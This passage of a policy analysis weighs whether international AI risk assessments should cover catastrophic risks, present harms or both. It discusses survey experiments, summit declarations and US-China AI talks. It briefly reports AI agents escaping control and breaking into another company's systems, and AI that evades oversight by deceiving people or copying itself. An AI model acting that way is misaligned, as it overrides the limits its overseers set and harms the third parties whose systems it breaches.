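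Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

The participants came from Prolific, an online research platform, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. The February 2024 study had 3,000 Americans, the May study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

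Participants rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated only AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. The June study included all three questions.

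The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on participants' average ratings. The adjusted P value indicates how likely chance would be to produce a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study (2024) | Scale | Effect of the headlines | Adjusted P |
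|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
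| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined, on the five-point scale, to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in February they raised it. In the June study, participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

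One result does fit the distraction objection. In May, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The June study did not reproduce it. June is the better test in some ways, because it had more participants and each rated every statement, whereas each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But the June participants were all American, while half the May participants were British, so it remains unclear whether the headlines affect British readers differently. Hoes and Gilardi called the results on impact mixed and concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

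The experiments cannot show how an institution divides its budget or its agenda. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could become more worried about all of them without having to choose, but a ministry that hires a specialist in biological weapons may be unable to afford one in discrimination law. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones, which does not rule out that effect in particular institutions.

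Talk of extinction may not even hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### News coverage, legislation and money

The available evidence on institutions consists mostly of counts. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, in 50.6%, and risks to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%. Existential risks received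 the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and the least in Africa.

A language model sorted the articles and made mistakes. The categories also put instructions for building biological weapons under "content safety", so the figure of 7.2% leaves out some coverage of possible catastrophes. An average over almost three years could also hide a short period, such as the spring of 2023, when extinction received far more coverage. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the claim that coverage of catastrophe has displaced coverage of present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that news media emphasise tangible harms to society more than research papers on AI risk do.

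American lawmakers have not ignored present harms either. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. They used a language model to identify which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out measures against them in any detail.

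| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 10 |
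| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fraud appears about four times as often as AI that pursues its own goals, and discrimination more than twice as often. But weapons and dangerous capabilities each appear more often than discrimination, so the comparison changes if catastrophic risk includes them. Lawmakers have paid hardly more attention to AI with its own goals than to inequality and environmental harm, so concern about such AI is unlikely to explain why they have neglected those harms. National security, which 415 of the 684 documents mention, more plausibly draws their attention away. Hung and colleagues suggested another explanation, that governments find it hard to agree on who gains and who loses.

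The count excludes most general laws, including those that prohibit fraud or discrimination whether or not anyone used AI, so it understates the protection people have against present harms. It also combines six years of documents, while a test of the distraction objection would compare the years before and after extinction became a prominent subject in 2023. That test would also have to separate the effect of the attention to extinction from the effect of ChatGPT, which was released months earlier.

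The evidence on research money is weaker still. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations as a sign that concern about catastrophe had not displaced them. But an organisation can keep its grants and still receive less than it would have if funders had not been concerned about existential risk. No published study appears to track how research budgets or regulators' working hours are divided between the two kinds of risk over time.

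The Safety Report dropped subjects such as bias and privacy in 2026, the kind of narrowing that the Bletchley critics feared. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the objection from an international assessment. But the UN's Scientific Panel published a report on a much wider range of harms the same year, which gave present harms a place in another assessment. Whether they lost attention overall depends on how much money and attention governments give to each assessment.

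Drafters can guard against distraction without leaving catastrophe out. They could reserve part of the budget for present harms and, as the open letter asked, give people with experience of those harms a say in the agenda. If their main worry is corporate influence, rules about who may sit on the panel and who pays for its work would address it more directly than excluding catastrophic risks, since a company could just as easily try to influence an assessment of copyright or employment.

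### Huw Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly answered the *Nature* editorial in July 2023. Both had a stake in the matter, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price was its former academic director. They first objected that people can worry about two things at once, especially when they are connected. For example, if addictive algorithms are contributing to a mental health crisis, they will make every other threat harder to deal with.

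Their other objection was that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors apply this principle when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Price later named the principle "big bang, low bar" and developed it in his own paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024).

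Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put the risk at about one in 100. Price argued that the standard for AI should be far stricter, because the lives of eight billion people might be at stake. He suggested the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger so confidently when some of the field's leading scientists were warning of it.

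A well-known difficulty with the principle is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the possible harm is large enough, anyone can block anything by imagining a terrible enough result. Price answered that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", although experts disagree widely about them. The comparison with aviation is also loose. Airlines can count accidents per flight because there are millions of flights, but it is unclear whether the matching figure for AI would be a risk per model, per year or per century.

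Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who would remove catastrophe from the agenda altogether, as the editorial's headline seemed to recommend, but a weaker one to the signatories of the open letter, who wanted more attention for present harms and a say in the discussion. A panel cannot use the principle to decide how much time to spend on catastrophe. The point about worrying about two things at once does not settle the matter for an organisation either, because an expert who spends a month on engineered pandemics has a month less for deepfakes.

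Price acknowledged that time and money are limited. He thought this was a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together, since separate groups of specialists would work less efficiently. Other people who fear a catastrophe draw the opposite conclusion, because they expect a body that covers many risks to do less about the worst ones.

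## The objection that a broad agenda weakens work on catastrophic risk

The dilution objection is that a body covering many kinds of harm does less about catastrophic risk. Both this and the distraction objection rest on the premise that governments have limited attention for AI, and each side expects its own subject to lose out. When the third international AI summit ended in Paris in February 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity and wanted future meetings to do more about the security risks of advanced AI. He also wanted governments to prepare for economic disruption, so he was not asking for an agenda limited to catastrophic risk.

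The objection combines four claims: officials' time is limited, arguments about values block agreement, other bodies already deal with present harms, and broad assessments are slow. A drafter could accept one and reject the rest, so they are worth considering separately.

### Four claims and the replies to them

The most intuitive claim is that a broad agenda takes time away from catastrophic risks. A summit lasts a day or two, and ministers read a summary rather than the full report, so each subject added to the summit or the summary leaves less room to discuss engineered pandemics.

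But a broader body may also have a bigger budget, because more governments expect to benefit from it. Its experts also have different specialties, so if an assessment dropped its chapter on discrimination, the lawyers and statisticians who would have written it could not write about viruses instead. Teams can draft chapters in parallel, so breadth adds little time at that stage. It adds more at the end, when everyone has to agree on the same few pages. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and their March 2023 session on its latest synthesis report, in Interlaken, Switzerland, ran about two days over. The objection about time therefore applies mostly to summaries and meetings, and drafters could address much of it by reserving space in both for severe risks.

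Another objection is that governments will never agree on subjects that involve values, such as speech and bias, so including them would stall the whole text, along with its work on catastrophic risk. This objection has some merit. Governments disagree, for example, about whether certain speech is misinformation or dissent. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from a widely used federal guide to AI risk. American delegates would struggle to endorse an international chapter on subjects that their own government wanted removed from its domestic guidance.

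But governments have agreed on these subjects before. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which includes a paragraph on fairness and bias. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution on AI that covered human rights and discrimination. General wording made agreement possible, because a resolution can condemn bias without defining it.

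Experts writing an assessment have less room for vagueness, because they have to decide what to measure. A hiring program, for example, often cannot both select men and women at equal rates and make errors about them at equal rates. So the claim about values is stronger for an assessment than for a declaration, at least if governments have to approve the assessment's wording. If they don't, the experts can report results under several definitions of fairness and let readers choose.

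A narrow mandate would not get rid of disputes over values either. A body that covered only catastrophic risk would still have to consider whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone run and alter them. That decision affects both the risk of biological weapons and whether poorer countries can own the technology or must rent it.

The Bletchley Declaration gives official support to the claim that other bodies already cover present harms, because it left the broader risks to existing forums. Many such forums exist. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, and many countries have data protection authorities and equality laws.

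A problem can have a forum and still be neglected, as the lack of systematic figures on AI-enabled fraud suggests. A data protection authority may also be unable to examine a foreign company's model, and many countries have no such authority. If existing bodies are a reason to leave deepfakes off the agenda, they are also some reason to leave off pandemics. In 2023 hardly any institution dealt with severe risks from general-purpose AI. By 2026 the Safety Report covered them, several countries had institutes testing for them, and EU law obliged the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce them. Biological weapons have had their own treaty since 1975, although it provides for no inspectors and has only a handful of support staff. For either subject, a drafter would do better to ask who has the staff, the data and the access to companies' models.

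The AI bodies, whatever their scope, have been much faster than the climate panel, the usual example of a slow assessment. The climate panel published its last two synthesis reports more than eight years apart, a schedule that would make an assessment of AI useless. The broad Scientific Panel published its first report about five months after its appointment, and its brief on the agent incidents two months later. The broader first full edition of the Safety Report came out in January 2025, about fourteen months after Bletchley, and the narrower second edition came out about a year later. The fourteen months also included setting up the project, so the narrowing may have saved no time.

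Climate reports are slow for other reasons, including several rounds of review and line-by-line approval by governments. Neither AI body needs that approval. The Scientific Panel may have lost some depth by working quickly, and it called its first report preliminary. Still, a drafter who wants quick assessments should be more concerned about the approval procedure than the list of subjects.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

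The AI summits are the most obvious test of this objection, because their agenda widened as the series went on. The names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Severe risks in the main texts | Main commitments | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks; cooperate on policy | 28 countries, including China and the US, and the EU |
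| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Governments to identify thresholds for severe risk; companies to publish safety policies | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies. China did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | None described; the signatories noted the earlier summits' voluntary commitments | Wider access to AI; work on its energy use and its effects on jobs | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India. The US and Britain did not sign |
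| New Delhi, February 2026 | None described; a general passage on secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills, science and shared tools | About 90 countries and organisations, including China, the US and Britain |

The table supports the objection only in part. Catastrophe was a main subject in 2023 and absent from the final declaration in 2026, but Seoul doesn't fit the pattern. The South Korean and British hosts had made innovation and inclusion official priorities alongside safety, and the ministers' statement covered even low-power computer chips and linguistic diversity. The ministers were still more precise about severe risks than anyone had been at Bletchley. They described AI that could help a terrorist group obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

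The governments then agreed to work out thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and to develop proposals before the summit in France. The companies also promised to publish their own thresholds by then. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The Paris statement contained no common thresholds. This is the clearest loss in the summit series, because governments had set a deadline for this work on catastrophic risk and arrived at a broader meeting without it. The statement's signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but the specific danger they singled out was AI's threat to the integrity of information. In New Delhi, the companies' new promises had also moved to other subjects. Several leading developers agreed to share anonymised data on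 how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Those tests could help the Tigrinya speakers whose medical translations go wrong, but they do little about biological weapons.

### Breadth or politics

The change of government in the United States is the most familiar alternative explanation. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Common thresholds would have needed American support because most leading developers are American, and after January that support was unlikely whatever the agenda.

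But the new administration cannot explain the Paris agenda, because the French organisers chose its themes during 2024, while Biden was president. The themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance. France had its own reasons for choosing them. Its government was courting investment in AI, and in late 2023 it had resisted strict EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect French developers. A government that is less worried about catastrophe, or more worried about losing an industry, will probably choose a broader agenda and also ask for less on severe risks. A broad agenda and weak commitments would then appear together without one having caused the other.

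Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is better evidence for the dilution objection. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. If that was the true reason, Britain, which had started the summit series, withheld its signature because the agenda left too little room for severe risks. Some observers suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to Washington. British ministers denied this, and the outside evidence is consistent with either explanation.

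The political mood affected bodies that had always had a narrow, technical agenda about as readily as it affected broad ones, which is evidence against blaming breadth for the summits' loss of focus on safety. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the international network of such institutes, which had grown out of an agreement in Seoul, also dropped "safety" from its name. Renaming a body doesn't necessarily change its work, and the network continued to compare methods for testing models.

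So politics explains better than breadth why severe risk faded from the declarations, although the broad agenda probably helped. A host can drop an awkward subject less noticeably when many other worthwhile subjects can replace it, whereas the omission would be obvious on a narrow agenda.

The number of signatories also rose, which further complicates the comparison. A text that 90 governments and organisations can accept will usually commit them to less than one that 28 can accept, even if both deal only with biological weapons. China did not sign the Seoul statement, the most detailed in the series.

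A more basic problem with using this evidence to draft an assessment is that the summit texts are political declarations. The Safety Report came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi meetings and described severe risks in detail each time. This scientific work continued even though the summits focused less on those risks, perhaps because the report's authors did not need each new host to approve their subject.

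### Britain's institute drops bias and free speech

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had set it up around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. The institute's early plans included bias and other effects of AI on society, as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

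Under the new remit, the institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to research crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit.

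The institute lost its politically contentious subjects but gained a team to work on fraud and child sexual abuse imagery, which are near-term harms by any definition. The change was therefore not a choice of long-term risks over near-term harms. Nearly every government treats both as crimes, while governments disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what counts as biased output or acceptable speech. The British decision is thus more relevant to the claim about values than to the claim about time. A drafter who accepted the claim about values could still include many present harms, provided most countries already prosecute them.

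It is hard to tell whether the change helped the work on catastrophic risk, because the government published no figures for how many staff had been studying bias or where they went. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its researchers continued to study loss of control. If he was right, the work on bias had used few resources, so dropping it freed little for other subjects. The main gain may have been political protection, since fewer people have a reason to attack an institute with "security" in its name and no remit over speech. That could matter a great deal to the institute's survival, although nobody can observe how many attacks the change prevented.

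A national institute's remit is also easier to narrow than an international one's. One minister could change the British institute's remit in a speech, and Britain's equality and data protection regulators could handle some of the work it dropped. If an international panel stopped assessing bias, a country without such regulators might have no other body to rely on.

### The US–China agreement of September 2026

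People who favour narrow mandates can also point to agreements between rivals. The United States and China compete over AI and disagree about almost everything a broad AI agreement would cover, from free speech to privacy, but both could suffer from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls. If narrow agreements are easier to reach, these two governments should be able to make one.

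Fear of catastrophe seemed to bring the United States and China into talks on AI in September 2026. It had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American and Chinese teams discussed AI beforehand, during wider trade talks, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described these talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024 under Biden. No second round followed that meeting, which shows that a narrow channel can lapse as easily as a broad one.

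Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. In separate statements issued as the visit ended, the two governments committed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

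*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both governments' texts. The White House promised a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for "SI incidents", which the report likened to a nuclear hotline. The Chinese government wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Neither government defined an incident in the quoted passages.

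Without a definition of an AI incident, the American and Chinese governments can each report what suits them and take offence when the other stays silent. Suppose that AI agents under test at an American company break into another American company's systems, as happened that summer. One could argue that China does not need to know, because the damage stayed on American networks, or that it does, because its own developers may be about to make the same mistake. A criminal gang's use of a Chinese model to defraud Americans might also count as either an AI incident or ordinary crime.

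Some vagueness is normal in such arrangements. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the cables and equipment but said only that it was for use in an emergency. They did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents each had to report at once. An open-ended channel can still be valuable if it works and the right people answer it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements about the AI channel also did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

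The negotiators knew what was missing. A Chinese commentary account, in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), cited a person involved on the Chinese side, who explained that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article listed the questions they would need to settle:

- What makes a risk "major", and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control?
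- Which incidents must each side report, how quickly, and with what information?
- What happens if one side fails to report?

A narrow deal turned out to need answers to these classification problems, just as a broad assessment would. The article also proposed placing the talks within a broader framework in which more countries would be heard, which supporters of narrow deals might not welcome. It mentioned deepfakes that damage public trust alongside models that threaten public safety.

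### What came of the November exchange

By early November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had described a dialogue in Shenzhen that would cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

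It is unclear whether the planned exchange took place. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still carried a caption describing the next round as set for November. Officials may have met privately, but neither government appears to have announced a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a date for opening the channel.

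Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese version includes only Xi's general remark about human control and doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

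Even so, the two governments were discussing a subject that UN member states had excluded from the Scientific Panel's mandate. Bilateral talks can cover subjects that the UN's 193 member states would rather leave out, and some of those subjects, such as AI in weapons systems, bear directly on catastrophic risk.

This gives some support to the claim that narrow deals are easier. The two governments agreed on something even while Trump was publicly resisting curbs on AI, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported from the White House summit. They also kept talking during a dispute over technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent maintained that competition would not affect the military understanding.

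However, the deal is broader than it looks. Only the incident channel has a restricted subject. A dialogue on "risks and benefits" could cover nearly everything in the UN panel's mandate. The AI commitments were also part of a larger package. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the package also included a two-month extension of the trade truce, Chinese purchases of American coal, work on rare earth supplies and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications. Governments that bargain over many subjects at once can trade a concession on one for a gain on another, so a channel for AI incidents might have been harder to agree on by itself.

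The number of parties also complicates the comparison. Two governments can settle a text in a week of meetings, whatever its subject. Testing whether a narrow scope itself helps would require comparing the channel with broad agreements that include the same two governments. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the New Delhi declaration in 2026, so breadth did not keep either of them away. Unlike those texts, the bilateral deal offered a practical mechanism that officials could use on the day something went wrong, provided the two sides build it.

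### Precision and continuity

None of these cases isolates the effect of breadth. The summits' agenda widened as hosts, signatories and the American government changed. Britain's institute narrowed its agenda but didn't publish what it had saved, and the US–China deal had only two parties and was bundled with trade. A broad agenda could still weaken a future international body's work on catastrophic risk, and the claim about ministers' time is plausible enough to plan for. But nobody could responsibly estimate how much a chapter on bias would weaken the work on pandemics.

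The cases do differ in how precisely governments described the work on severe risks and in who was responsible for finishing it. In Seoul, governments named the risks, the task and the deadline within a broad agenda. They then left the task to a summit series whose next host had other priorities. In September 2026, the United States and China chose a narrow subject but left most of the task undefined. A mandate can address both problems if its drafters name the severe risks that experts must report on in every edition, set the dates, and give the job to a standing group of authors. A new host or a new government in one capital could not then quietly reassign the work.

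## Choosing between one assessment, two, or a core with supplements

Once drafters have named the severe risks and set the dates, they have to decide how many bodies will assess those risks and what form the reports will take. One body could publish a single report on everything from deepfakes to loss of control. Two bodies could divide the subject, each with its own authors and budget. Or one body could publish a short core report on a fixed schedule and add supplements, some planned and some in response to events.

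The choice affects how quickly experts can publish, how many governments will regard the result as legitimate, how much specialist knowledge goes into each part, and whether some important risk goes unassessed. Drafters would start with the Safety Report and the Scientific Panel already in place, and the scopes of the two overlap.

### What the two existing assessments cover

The *International AI Safety Report* started out broad. Its first full edition (Bengio, 2025) covered 13 risks of general-purpose AI. Seven concerned fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and jobs. The other six concerned bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the global divide in AI research, and market concentration. The chapter on market concentration included "single points of failure", the danger that one flaw could spread widely if hospitals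 and banks all relied on the same few models.

A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped those six chapters, kept the other seven, and added one on human autonomy. The new chapter examines whether relying on AI weakens people's critical thinking and whether AI companions make some users lonelier.

They narrowed the scope after what Bengio called extensive consultation, and gave two main reasons. The first was that scientific understanding is weakest at the frontier, so a careful summary of the evidence is especially useful to governments there. The second was that a narrower report would complement wider assessments, including the Scientific Panel's.

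The argument from uncertainty only partly explains which chapters were dropped. Bias was dropped, and researchers have studied it heavily, so governments may have had less need of another summary. But Bengio and colleagues kept harms from AI-generated media, even though they described the evidence on them as robust. They also dropped the environment, even though the Panel's July report for the United Nations found that nobody yet measures AI's environmental effects in a standard way across its whole life cycle.

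Relying on the Panel was also risky, because the General Assembly appointed its members in the same month that the narrower Safety Report came out, and the Panel published nothing until July. For five months, a government that wanted an account of AI and privacy from either body had to use the Safety Report's 2025 edition. The delay did little harm, but a two-year dispute over the appointments would have done more. A body that hands over a subject would do better to keep covering it until its successor has published something.

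Judging by the tables of contents, the 2026 edition gives no more space to catastrophic risk, although it dropped six chapters on other risks. Those chapters had taken up about 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks, and the corresponding part of the 2026 edition runs to about 51 pages. The chapter on loss of control shrank from ten pages to eight, and the chapter on biological and chemical weapons from nine to seven. Anyone who believes that breadth dilutes work on severe risks would have expected those chapters to grow. The comparison is rough because the layouts differ, and the 2026 edition also added forecasts and scenarios of AI's progress. A shorter report may also find more readers.

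The Panel's report is broader than either edition of the Safety Report. It has seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The same text describes sexual deepfakes of children, the loss of control over AI agents, and a programme that screened more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It is less detailed than the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Its findings on all seven domains fill about 18 pages, whereas the Safety Report devotes eight to loss of control alone. But the Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

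| Subject | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | Scientific Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal content and manipulation | Chapters | Chapters | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Chapter | Chapter | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Chapter | Chapter | Included, except military aspects |
| Loss of control | Chapter | Chapter | Included |
| Jobs | Chapter | Chapter | Included |
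| Human autonomy | No chapter | Chapter | Included |
| Bias, privacy, environment | Chapters | No chapters | Included |
| Market concentration, global research divide | Chapters | No chapters | Included |
| Copyright | Chapter | No chapter | Listed for further study |
| Benefits of AI | Not assessed | Not assessed | Included |
| Narrow AI, built for one task | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | Included, but not the main subject |
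| Military uses | Outside the scope | No chapter | Outside the mandate |

### One body, and the brief on AI agents

A single broad body is most likely to struggle when something happens at the frontier of AI while its experts are busy with other work. The Scientific Panel faced that situation within weeks of its first report, when the escape of OpenAI's agents became public. The General Assembly's resolution allowed the panel to issue thematic briefs between annual reports. It published one on 21 September, within three months of the incident's end and two days before the Security Council's meeting on advanced AI.

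The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. It reviewed practices from other dangerous industries, such as incident reporting in aviation, but did not recommend any of them.

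So a broad mandate did not prevent a fast response to a frontier risk. An annual edition with a narrow scope would have been slower. The February 2026 Safety Report, which used evidence published before December 2025, had concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. Readers who wanted to know whether the summer's events changed that judgement needed an answer before the next edition. The Safety Report can also publish between editions, as it did with a "Key Update" in October 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. For urgent subjects, permission to publish short papers matters more than how many risks an assessment covers.

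The brief is a weaker test of the Panel's expertise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If both companies had kept quiet, the Panel would have had little to analyse. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it may revise. Publishing quickly and keeping a public record of later changes is a reasonable compromise, though a minister may read only the first version.

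A body that publishes quickly also has to decide which subjects deserve a quick assessment. In July the Panel had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules among the subjects of its planned briefs, but it published the brief on agents first. Tucker and colleagues, who blamed the company more than the agents, asked why the Panel had chosen this incident over all the others and criticised its "structural opacity".

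The Panel had good reason to start with an incident that was recent, serious and due for discussion at the Security Council, and one brief is too few to show that it favours frontier risks. But the critics of 2023 feared this pattern, in which startling events keep pushing chronic harms down the list. A mandate could require the experts to publish their reasons for choosing each subject, and to finish announced briefs by a stated date even if they deal with an emergency first.

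A single body under the General Assembly has an advantage in legitimacy, because every UN member has a vote there and the Panel's experts come from every region. It also leaves few gaps within its scope, because it has no sister organisation to leave topics to. But it is weak on depth, because a panel of forty people that must cover crop forecasting, labour markets and deceptive AI will have only a few specialists in each.

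### Two bodies, as Carnegie and Oxford proposed

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, and an AI governance group at Oxford University held a workshop on who should assess AI's risks. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on that discussion in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* and concluded that no single institution could assess those risks well.

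They thought that people want conflicting things from an assessment. A report limited to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits, including major powers such as China and France. A wider report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed research is the most dependable source, but companies keep much of the newest information private. Officials are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but they may also weaken them.

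Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits over a cycle of several years. Governments would be deeply involved in drafting it, roughly as they are in climate reports. Independent scientists would write the other report at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. The scientists would control the text, though governments might endorse the questions it addresses.

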